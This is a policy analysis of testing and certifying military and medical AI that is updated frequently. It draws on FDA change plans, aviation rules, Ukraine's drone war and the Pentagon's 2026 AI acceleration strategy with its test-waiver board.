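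Most manufacturers seem not to change their models after authorization. Marketed devices are generally locked at that point, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI that changes over time. FDA's scheme has therefore rarely been applied to models that change monthly, let alone weekly.

### A lung-scan model and its second version

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. It gives a yes-or-no result, which specialists weigh alongside other evidence. On 30 June 2025, Imvaria applied to add a change plan, and FDA cleared it on 7 November, just over four months later.

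Under the plan, Imvaria may change the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests (FDA, 2025). The main risk of all three changes is that the new model does worse, or works on a narrower range of patients. Imvaria must test each new version by the same statistical standards as the original and show that it is not unacceptably worse.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 2 adds a second network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. When those details are missing, the system uses version 1. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author, so the paper is the company's account of its own product. It dates the plan to the device's original authorization, but FDA's records show that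 the plan came later.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the model identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the model classified correctly, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 got six more patients right overall. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, which leaves ten disagreements. With P positive flips and F negative flips:

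P + F = 10 and P − F = 6, so P = 8 and F = 2.

The update corrected eight mistakes and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the improvement may not be real. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference, and they describe the gains as modest.

Version 2 comfortably passed its main test, which was to show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1. That margin is generous for a model that finds 41% of cases, because a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The plan also requires the model to detect the disease in at least 30% of patients who have it and recognise its absence in at least 80% of those who don't. A military program that copied the ten-point margin could replace a model that finds 92% of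 vehicles with one that finds 83%.

Imvaria had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1. It also trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, so the study tests a design change and doesn't show what happens when a manufacturer retrains on new data.

There is little evidence about other updated devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, but the figures do not separate updated devices from unchanged ones. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so FDA's database of adverse events will not provide the missing evidence either.

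### Aviation starts with frozen models

The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction and has concentrated on fixed models. A manufacturer can retrain a fixed model on the ground, but the result is a new version of an approved product.

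In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work together with them, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would fit this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee formed in 2019 by two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The draft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, went out for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but it isn't clear whether it met that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a separate report on gaps in the standard's coverage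 of reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027, so manufacturers of agents like those on the X-62A may have to wait longer for a complete standard.

Neither agency seems to have final rules specifically for retraining, but existing practice makes the likely steps fairly clear. Suppose a company sells a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, and it retrains the model on pictures of snow. Aviation authorities already class design changes as minor or major, depending on whether they could appreciably affect things like reliability or how the aircraft operates. A qualified manufacturer can often approve a minor change itself, while a major one needs the authority's approval.

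The company would also have to update its evidence. EASA expects evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed and tested it for. This evidence includes data controls, robustness tests, monitoring in service and a link to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. Adding snow would extend the domain, so the company would need to test the model in snow and check that it still finds dry runways. EASA also expects configuration control, which means recording exactly which version is on which aircraft.

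The aviation scheme is slower than FDA's because important changes go back to the regulator, but the declared domain would be useful to the military. If testers had approved the vehicle model only for summer woodland in Europe, a unit taking it to the desert would know it was using the model outside its tested conditions.

### Which military changes a plan could cover

A change plan could fix a weakness in the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, which leaves program managers to write their own criteria for retesting. The program would have to propose pass marks before anyone knew whether the next release would meet them, and an office outside the program would approve those marks. Developers could then release each routine update as soon as it passed.

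For the vehicle-recognition model, the comparison with FDA's guidance looks like this:

| Change to the vehicle model | Closest medical case | Suitable for a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| More images of vehicles it already recognises | Retraining on more scans of the same kind of patient | Yes |
| A new make of camera | A new make of scanner that produces the same type of image | Yes, with tests on the new camera |
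| New camouflage on a known vehicle | None | Partly, because the plan can fix the test method but not the images |
| Predicting which vehicles are about to fire | Predicting instability before it begins | No |
| Choosing targets without an analyst | A change in the device's intended use | No |

The third row is the difficult one because an enemy can study a recognition model and adapt to evade it, whereas diseased lungs do not change their appearance to escape detection. The enemy may not even need a new technique. Suppose a model detects 20% of vehicles under a certain type of netting and 93.5% of all others. If 2% of vehicles are under that netting, the overall detection rate is 0.98 × 93.5% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 92%. If the enemy notices the weakness and puts half its vehicles under the netting, the same model's overall rate falls to about 57%.

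A medical plan measures performance on data that represent the expected patients. A military plan would also need a separate pass mark for each important condition, however rare it is today, and a team that looks for new weaknesses in every release. The program could approve the team's methods in advance and let the team choose new examples each time. These additions make the plan more expensive, but without them a release could pass every agreed test and still fail against an enemy who had observed the system in use.

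### Learning the true answer

Medicine usually has better reference answers than a drone unit, which may never find out what was under camouflage netting. In the Fibresolve study, surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the patients, and specialists combined the laboratory findings with later follow-up. Even so, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reported a median of 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis.

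Medicine's advantage here is easy to exaggerate. An August 2026 study, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, found that only three of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' outcomes. FDA's scheme relies much more on stored cases with known diagnoses than on what happens to patients afterwards.

The military can build similar collections by filming its own vehicles and captured ones on test ranges, where someone knows what is under every camouflage net. A shortage of verified answers therefore need not prevent testing before release. The shortage is a bigger problem after release, when the military has to find out whether a model that did well on the range also does well in combat.

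### The change nobody planned for

Change plans cover only the changes a manufacturer can anticipate at submission. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative products. A hospital can usually keep using the old version while FDA considers an unexpected change, but a military unit facing a new kind of decoy may not be able to wait the four months that Imvaria waited for its plan.

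A military plan would therefore need an emergency route. A commander could accept an untested update for a few weeks while testers examined it, provided that crews were clearly warned and the previous version was ready to reinstall. After that, the update would need either a proper test result or a new decision by someone more senior. Program offices might start calling routine updates emergencies because that route was quicker. Publishing the number of emergency releases, even without their content, would make this harder to hide.

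Enforcement would also be weaker in the military. The FDA can take legal action against a company that ignores its plan, while the Pentagon buys, uses and approves its own systems. A military plan would have little force unless an office outside the program could block a release that violated it.

### Certificates that follow a model through its life

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. Each would have its own required property, target and method of collecting evidence. An examiner could award three certificates or combine them under rules agreed beforehand.

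They tried this on a program that detects malware (malicious software). This is closer to the military problem than a lung scan is, because people who write malware try to disguise it. The examiners wanted to know whether the program would still detect disguised malware.

| Part examined | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No examples planted by an attacker | Passed |
| Training process | Two specified techniques for making the model harder to fool | Failed, because the developers had used neither |
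| Finished model | Catches more than 95% of disguised malware | Failed, because it caught none |

An ordinary test of the model would also have exposed the failure. The separate results help explain it by showing that the data were clean but the training process had left out the protective techniques. With this information, developers would have a good idea of what to change before the next release.

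The third test is also useful for models that change often. The examiners disguised files themselves and tried them on the detector, rather than relying on a stored set. They could repeat this on every release, with new examples each time. Military testers could similarly give a camouflage team a day to hide vehicles from each new model.

Anisetti and colleagues argue that certification has to follow a model's changes throughout its life and should help steer them. Their three-part structure could save work when a model changes. If developers add pictures of new netting but keep the same training code, the process certificate could carry over, while examiners check the new pictures and test the new model. If the developers rewrite the training code, they would need all three parts certified again.

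The proposal is still at an early stage. Anisetti and colleagues examined one detector at one point in time, so they did not show how many certificates would remain valid through a year of retraining. They also left systems built from several models, such as Maven Smart System, for later work. Run-to-run variation also limits the process certificate, as it does any pipeline approval.

A certificate also has to account for drift. If it covers only the April model's data, code and weights, it will remain valid even if the enemy adopts new netting in May. Aviation's declared operational domain could solve this. The certificate would list the conditions the testers had covered, and intelligence officers who saw the new netting could suspend the certificate for enemy vehicles that might be using it. Crews could keep using the model where the old conditions still held, and would know where not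 to rely on it.

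## Ukraine: the case that slow testing is itself a military risk

If officials suspend a model's certificate because the enemy has adopted new netting, crews learn not to trust the model on that netting, but they must fight with it or with no model at all until a replacement passes its tests. Supporters of fast delivery conclude that the time a test takes is itself a danger. They argue that an update can't protect anyone while it waits for a test report, and that if the enemy changes its equipment every few weeks, the finished report will describe a threat that no longer exists. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy adopts much of this argument. The best evidence for it comes from Ukraine, where each side keeps changing its drones and jammers to defeat the other's.

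### How long a weapon keeps its advantage

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. The Army ran the operational test of a new version in Arizona in early 2014, and DOT&E found it effective and suitable, with an estimated reliability of 97% against a requirement of 90%. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024) reports that about 70% of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukrainian crews first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, took the figures in his testimony to Congress from Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the British think tank RUSI.

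Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post describe a slower fall, from more than 50% in early 2023 to under 10% over several months. Ukraine's military command, which prepared them, cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many impacts were not observed. Either way, the shell lost most of its accuracy in less than a year. By late 2023, the 2014 finding was little help to Ukrainian gunners. It wasn't necessarily wrong, but it concerned reliability rather than accuracy under jamming, and a test in Arizona could hardly have reproduced what Russia would do nine years later.

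A quick patch can restore some of the loss. In February 2023 Ukraine began dropping JDAMs, bombs with satellite guidance kits. Within weeks, jamming was making them miss by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. Another twelve weeks of testing would have delayed the May version until August, by which time Russia had already responded to it. The hit rate still exceeded 60% for much of the year, so the bomb remained useful.

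Drones seem to follow a similar cycle. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American think tank CNA, estimated that new drones and new defences against them appeared every two weeks to three months, according to the policy institute CEPA. Patt told Congress that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks, and that a radio lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacing.

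The contest over Russia's Shahed attack drones has moved more slowly. By July 2025 Russia had changed the drones' design and its tactics enough that a higher share were getting through, according to testimony by FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. In some months that autumn, almost 19% of Russian drones reached their targets. By March 2026 the share had fallen to 8%, a drop CEPA attributed partly to interceptor drones. In May, Ukrainian officials said Russia was fitting jammers to its attack drones to defeat those interceptors (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses*).

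Some weapons hold up much better against jamming. Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small air-dropped glide bomb, in November 2023, and nearly 90% of those it dropped hit their targets in assessments that ran until April 2024. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was also harder to jam because it has two other ways to navigate besides GPS. Ukrainian officials still expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to become less effective within a year. But a program can probably spend longer testing a weapon that has a second way to navigate than one that depends on a single signal.

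### How Ukrainian teams change their drones

For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian front-line troops, manufacturers and Australian defence officials, and found that Ukraine's innovation cycles lasted weeks instead of months or years. Many of the changes concerned FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. In 2023 these drones mainly used two radio bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so defenders needed many more jammers to cover them. Developers also moved from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies.

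Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Others carry software that guides them over the last part of their flight, so they can still hit their targets if jamming disrupts the pilot's control.

Having programmers close to the fighting seems to help. According to Patt, Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% "efficiency", while those that relied on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. Patt doesn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also have better pilots, so faster updates probably don't explain the whole gap. But if they explained only a third of it, a unit at 20% would rise to 30% and hit 50% more targets with the same number of drones.

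Units in combat can also test an update to a cheap drone quickly. The pilot watches through the drone's camera and often knows within minutes whether the flight succeeded. If an update raised the hit rate from 20% to 50%, about 40 flights with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ukraine used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month on average in 2025, which is 80 in less than 20 minutes across the whole country. No American test range could produce results nearly that fast.

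Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If an update makes one drone in 1,000 turn back towards its own side, units would need about 3,000 flights to be fairly sure of seeing it happen. Ukraine as a whole flew that many in half a day, but a single unit would need far longer, and many units have their own versions of the software. Units would have to share records carefully to notice the pattern. It isn't clear how Ukrainian teams check guidance software before releasing it, or how often that software steers a drone into the wrong object.

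### When does waiting cost more than it saves?

A simple model can show how long a test is worth waiting for. Suppose an update would be worth 100 if the program released it today. The units are arbitrary, but they could stand for vehicles saved or targets hit. The enemy is adapting, so the update loses half its remaining value every six weeks. If testing delays it by t weeks, then:

value lost = 100 × (1 − 2^(−t/6))

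Suppose also that the test has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause a loss of 500. On average, the test prevents a loss of 0.05 × 500 = 25.

A two-week test loses about 21 and saves 25, so it is worth running. A twelve-week test loses 75 to save the same 25, so the troops would be better off with the untested update. The longest test worth running lasts about two and a half weeks.

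The numbers are invented, and changing just one of them can reverse either result:

| Assumption | Test is worth | Two-week test costs | Twelve-week test costs | Which test pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 25 | 21 | 75 | Two-week only |
| Value halves every 1.7 weeks | 25 | 56 | 99 | Neither |
| Value halves every 30 weeks | 25 | 5 | 24 | Both |
| 3% chance of catching the fault | 15 | 21 | 75 | Neither |
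| Fault would cost 100 | 5 | 21 | 75 | Neither |
| Fault would cost 2,000 | 100 | 21 | 75 | Both |

The halving time of 1.7 weeks comes from Patt's figures for Excalibur, assuming a steady decline from 70% to 6% in six weeks. At that rate, even a five-day test is barely worthwhile. If the slower fall in the Ukrainian assessments took four months, the hit rate halved about every seven and a half weeks and a three-week test would be worthwhile, so the two accounts of the same shell lead to quite different policies.

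The original figures also overstate the value of the two-week test, because they are based on the assumption that it catches as much as the twelve-week one. The shorter test is worth its delay only if it has at least about a 4% chance of catching the fault. The twelve-week test would need a 15% chance.

The harm from a delay also depends on what prompts the enemy to adapt. The model assumes that the update loses value while it waits, which is realistic for a patch against a jammer that Russia is already changing. But Russia is unlikely to develop a countermeasure to a new radio frequency before drones start using it, so a test would postpone most of the benefit instead of destroying it. Troops would still go without the update in the meantime, and some might die as a result, but the test report would not be out of date when it arrived.

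For the vehicle-recognition model, a program could estimate most of these numbers. Intelligence officers know roughly how often the enemy has changed its camouflage, and the program can count how often testing found a serious fault in past releases. The harm from mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle is harder to express in the same units as the harm from missing a tank, but someone has to compare the two because any choice of test length implies a comparison.

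### The bomb that skipped its operational test

In April 2024 Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, described an air-launched weapon that a company had adapted for ground launch and the Pentagon had rushed to Ukraine. Officials told the company to "just test for safety", since the operational testing would take place against the Russians. LaPlante said "it didn't work". The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been ‘Thrown Aside’ By Ukraine?* reports that he blamed electromagnetic interference, problems with launching from the ground, and the tactics and training that went with the weapon.

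LaPlante didn't name the weapon, but Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Defense One that it was very likely the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb. This combines a rocket motor with the GBU-39, the same bomb that hit its target nearly 90% of the time when Ukraine dropped it from aircraft. Good results from one configuration did not carry over to another, much as F-35 functions that worked on the old computers failed on the new ones.

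A short trial with typical crews and a GPS jammer might have exposed at least the problems with tactics and training. The United States publicly promised the bomb in February 2023, and the first reports of its use in combat came a year later, so a two-week trial would have lengthened the wait by only about 4%. By March 2025 the manufacturers had upgraded the bomb to resist jamming and could deliver it within days, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Shell shock* (2025), which cites Reuters.

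LaPlante also said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a faulty weapon three times and then throw it aside. The delay model leaves this out. If crews also refuse the repaired version, the first bad release deprives them of the benefit of both versions.

Supporters of fast delivery can reasonably answer that only Russia could show what Russian jamming would do. Nickolas Guertin, then director of the operational test office, admitted that it often takes three to five years to build an accurate simulation of a threat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accelerate Weapons Testing Or … Fail?* (2023). Guertin also wanted faster testing and warned that the United States would fall behind China without it. A trial in 2023 would probably have used a crude copy of Russia's jammers, but it could still have shown whether crews knew how to use the weapon.

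### Expendable drones and weapons that choose targets

Many of Ukraine's fastest updates are to radios and navigation on drones that pilots expect to lose. If an update breaks the video link, infantry relying on that drone may be harmed, but the pilot notices immediately, loses one drone and can go back to the old software.

A bad update to a fighter's flight controls can kill the pilot before anyone can reinstall the old version. If a retrained model starts labelling ambulances as armoured vehicles, weeks may pass before anyone finds out what the strikes hit. Faults like these can easily fall in the last row of the table, where even the twelve-week test is worthwhile.

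How much testing a drone needs depends on what its software can decide, not on the drone's price. If a pilot chooses a tank and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a fault will usually make the drone miss. If the software can choose a different vehicle after the radio link fails, a cheap drone can make the same mistake as an expensive one, and Ukraine could send out thousands with the same fault on the same day.

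American supporters of faster procurement also cite China. US Representative Rob Wittman warned that China is studying how drones, electronic warfare and rapid adaptation affect combat in Ukraine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Ukraine Effect’ Stress-Testing US Defense Procurement*. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns with China. Such learning is a good reason to expect quick Chinese countermeasures in a war, but it is not evidence that China fields its own AI without careful testing. Chinese commanders would have as much reason as American ones to fear a model that fails in combat.

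### Making tests faster instead of skipping them

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) suggests matching the method of testing to the speed at which a system must change. The board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, gave three examples of machine learning:

| System | How often it needs updating | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of major targets | Relatively infrequently | Takes part in independent testing of the system |
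| Jammers against roadside bombs | Within days or hours | Reviews the overall results of automated tests |
| Electronic warfare that adapts during a fight | Faster than people can react | Tests limits on the system's inputs and outputs beforehand |

The board considered existing test methods generally adequate for target recognition, because major targets and sensors change slowly and developers have training data from different environments. That looks optimistic given Maven's trouble with unfamiliar terrain. The vehicle model might need only occasional updates in peacetime, but it would need them within days once an enemy started adapting its camouflage.

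For ordinary software in weapons, the board recommended separating out the functions that affect safety so that the rest can change quickly. It also wanted program offices to fund teams that track new threats continuously. At present, a program can take years to get from setting its requirements to its final operational test, and the enemy's weapons often improve in that time.

The board also found that skipping early tests can make a program slower. Recent hypersonic weapons programs had tried to save time by dropping gradual tests of components and going straight to full-scale flights, most of which failed.

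In *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), Collins and Senechal made the broader proposal that testing should start when the military first identifies a need and continue for as long as the system is in service, with repeated tests after fielding for models that keep changing. Contractor and developmental tests would use realistic missions from the start, so that operational testers could reuse the results instead of waiting to begin their own work. Testers would combine evidence from simulations, test ranges and earlier versions using Bayesian statistics, which update an estimate as new results arrive. This is a more formal way to give old trials partial weight.

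The delay model helps explain why dividing a test into stages can work better than shortening it. Suppose two days of automated tests have a 2.5% chance of catching the serious fault, and the full two weeks of testing have a 5% chance. The first two days of delay lose about 3 and save 12.5. The remaining twelve days lose another 17 and also save only 12.5, so they aren't worth waiting for, even though the two-week test as a whole saves more than it loses. The program should release the update after two days and continue testing the fielded version. If the later tests find the fault, crews can go back to the old version. This plan works well for a drone's radio but poorly for its flight controls, where a fault could crash the drone before crews roll back the software.

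Many programs are not set up to work this way. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that the Pentagon had neither written the continuum into policy nor adopted it in practice. Officials in nearly half of the eight weapons programs GAO examined said they had not consulted testers when they drew up their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. They also said that test organizations had traditionally held back their findings until the final report was signed. Sharing findings earlier would give developers more time to fix faults without cutting any tests.

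GAO made 13 recommendations, calling on the Pentagon and the services to require programs to involve testers in their acquisition strategies, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system) and collect users' opinions throughout. GAO found that the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases already reflected some of these practices, but the rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

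GAO also disputed that testing causes most of the delay. Programs often start with unrealistic plans, and testing then reveals existing problems. The Pentagon's major weapons programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. Finishing every program's final test three months sooner would cut that average by only about 2%. For a software patch that takes a week to write, three months of testing would make up more than 90% of the wait.

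## The 2026 AI strategy: new models within 30 days and a board that can waive tests

When testing makes up most of the wait for a software patch, the Pentagon can shorten the wait by testing faster or testing less. Its January 2026 AI strategy allows both. The strategy set a target of 30 days for bringing the newest commercial AI models into use and created a board that can waive many of the department's own testing rules. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a list of what the board has waived.

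### The January memorandum

Hegseth signed the strategy, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), on 9 January and announced it three days later in a speech at SpaceX. It was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the effort. One gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial AI models, another develops AI agents for battle management, and a third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth gave each project six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration with users.

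The memorandum directs the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to agree on a schedule with vendors that lets the Pentagon deploy their newest models "within 30 days of public release". Meeting this schedule becomes a primary criterion for future model purchases. Read strictly, the rule requires only that the Pentagon be able to deploy a model within 30 days, so officials could still reject one that failed a test. But the 30 days start at public release, so if a vendor takes three weeks to prepare a version for classified networks, testers have nine days left.

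The passage on "blockers" is harder to interpret. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorities to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Read literally, this would mean removing whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of ranges or data, which testers would welcome. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes sense only if tests are themselves among the obstacles.

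Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a model behave as its developers and users intend. The memorandum doesn't define the word, and Hegseth may have meant agreement between offices. If he meant AI behaviour, he made one judgement for every system, although which risk is greater depends on what the system does.

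The memorandum's measures of success also favour speed. The CDAO must report monthly on how fast the seven projects deploy, and must rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The CDAO could count serious errors as part of "mission impact", but the memorandum contains no instruction to do so. A manager who spends two weeks on tests could therefore fall in the rankings without credit for the faults those tests found.

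### What the board can and cannot waive

The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules the Pentagon made for itself, but not acts of Congress. The September 2026 software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, helps distinguish the two. It cites three sections of Title 10 for the operational test office's duties, and the Department of War's own instructions and manuals for most of the detailed procedures.

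| Duty | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Having a Director of operational testing who reports to the Secretary and Congress | Section 139 | No |
| Operational testing before a major weapons program goes beyond its first small batches | Section 4171 | No |
| Live-fire tests of major systems and munitions | Section 4172 | No |
| Operational tests of software releases | 2024 software testing manual | Yes |
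| Independent test data and retesting plans for AI models | 2024 AI testing manual | Yes |
| Tests and senior approval of changed autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
| Authority to operate | Risk management framework | The procedure, but not duties under federal information-security law |
| AI benchmarks before deployment and monitoring afterwards | 2026 software instruction | Yes |

The law still guarantees some important tests for a new fighter or missile, because sections 4171 and 4172 cover major weapons and munitions on their way to full production. A commercial language model never reaches that kind of production decision, so the board can waive nearly every test requirement that would apply to it.

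The board's power to waive the operational test office's manuals is less certain. The manuals are department policy, but section 139 gives the office its power to set that policy. A Director who objected to a waiver could go straight to the Secretary and report the matter to Congress. But the Secretary created the board and might support its decision.

The memorandum made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, responsible for setting up the board. The under secretary also sets policy for developmental testing and, according to GAO, has overseen the CDAO since August 2025. One official is therefore responsible for fielding AI quickly, for many of the testing rules it must meet, and for the board that can waive them. Congress requires operational testing to remain separate.

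Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with clearing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but they don't name any waiver. There is no public list of waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has waived an operational test, a hiring form or nothing.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 law article from George Washington University, argues that the memorandum turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". This is a serious objection if the burden of justification has shifted from program offices that want to skip a test to testers who want to keep it. However, programs such as Kessel Run were already going without tests and had no formal waiver. A waiver from the board would at least have a date and a responsible official, and Congress could ask to see it. The Pentagon could also publish how many test waivers the board grants, and for what kinds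 of system, without revealing much to an enemy.

### Why a vendor's new model is harder to test

The team that retrains the vehicle-recognition model chooses the training images and keeps the old weights. With a commercial language model, the vendor decides what to train on and whether to keep the old weights, mostly with civilian customers in mind.

The Pentagon may know little about the result. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. If testers can't find out whether the training data included their test questions, they have to write new ones and keep them secret. They may also lose the old version of a model if the vendor withdraws it, unless the contract guarantees access. Models with downloadable weights avoid that problem, because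 the Pentagon can keep its own copy.

A language model also does many more kinds of work. The vehicle model picks from a fixed list of labels, so testers can count its mistakes. Staff might ask a language model both to summarise intercepted messages and to rank targets, and a good score on summaries is weak evidence that it ranks targets well.

Testers also can't assume that two leading models are equally reliable. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Current models probably do better, but a range that wide is a good reason to test each vendor's model separately.

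Churn is also much less useful here. Two versions of a language model will almost never write the same summary, so their churn would be close to 100% even if both summaries were accurate. Someone has to read both and decide whether the differences matter. Testers can still count negative flips on questions with fixed answers, which are easier to compare.

Kane and Chaudhry write that generative models "change constantly" and that this makes testing a system once and deploying it forever obsolete. The first claim is slightly imprecise, because a language model's weights can stay fixed between releases, like the vehicle model's. If the contract lets the Pentagon keep one version unchanged, testers have a frozen baseline. But they lack an operational test procedure written for such a model, since the 2024 AI manual excludes generative AI.

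### The case for 30 days

In his speech, Hegseth presented delay as a danger to troops. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes him as calling barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The memorandum also calls for updates faster than the enemy can adapt, and the best evidence for this approach comes from Ukraine's drone war.

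For language models, the pace of commercial releases matters at least as much. If a vendor releases a better model every three months and approval takes 30 days, staff have the newest version two-thirds of the time. If approval takes six months, which was the fast end of the range for a first authority to operate, they are always two versions behind. The older model may make mistakes that the vendor has already fixed, so keeping it isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

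*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the American research institute FPRI, argues that the Pentagon's historical weakness is adopting technology, not inventing it. It therefore considers it reasonable to match the pace of commercial releases, though it acknowledges that speed brings safety risks. The failure of AOC 10.2, the air operations program that preceded Kessel Run, supports this argument.

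Thirty days is also enough time for a reasonable amount of testing, at least for desk work. Suppose testers choose 20 common tasks and grade 300 answers on each. If a model gets 90% right on a task, 300 answers are enough to measure that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. At ten minutes an answer, the grading takes 1,000 hours, or about two weeks for a dozen analysts. If five vendors each release a major model every three months, the same analysts could test all 20 releases in a year.

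This would be cheap by the Pentagon's standards, but it would miss a lot. Some tasks need a specialist to spend an hour on each answer. The 20 tasks would also leave out many specialised uses. CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 AI uses in February 2026, though many probably don't involve language models. Graded answers also can't show whether a targeting team under pressure would notice a bad recommendation. Finding out takes a trial with typical crews, which few test organisations could arrange every month.

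The memorandum directs the CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation", which leaves room to test models more thoroughly for some uses than for others. The Pentagon could sensibly release a new model for drafting and summarising after the two-week test, but keep the older one in strike planning until crews have tried the replacement. A single 30-day target for every use discourages this.

Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has found out where a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it. They also warn that staff may trust a model too much because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. Testing helps with both problems if users learn the results.

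### Eight vendors and a presidential memorandum

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements that cleared AI from eight companies for use on secret and more highly classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic, whose Claude model was already in use on classified networks through Maven, was not among them.

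Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner. Having several suppliers makes sense, because a dispute with a sole supplier can leave staff without a tool they depend on. It also means more testing, though some of the eight companies mainly provide infrastructure and so add less of it. Some were still finalising their contracts in May, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation staff, equipment or legal capacity to match.

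On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It calls for agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The published text contains no 30-day deadline, although Kane and Chaudhry describe it as requiring deployment within a month. The 30-day target comes from the Pentagon's January strategy.

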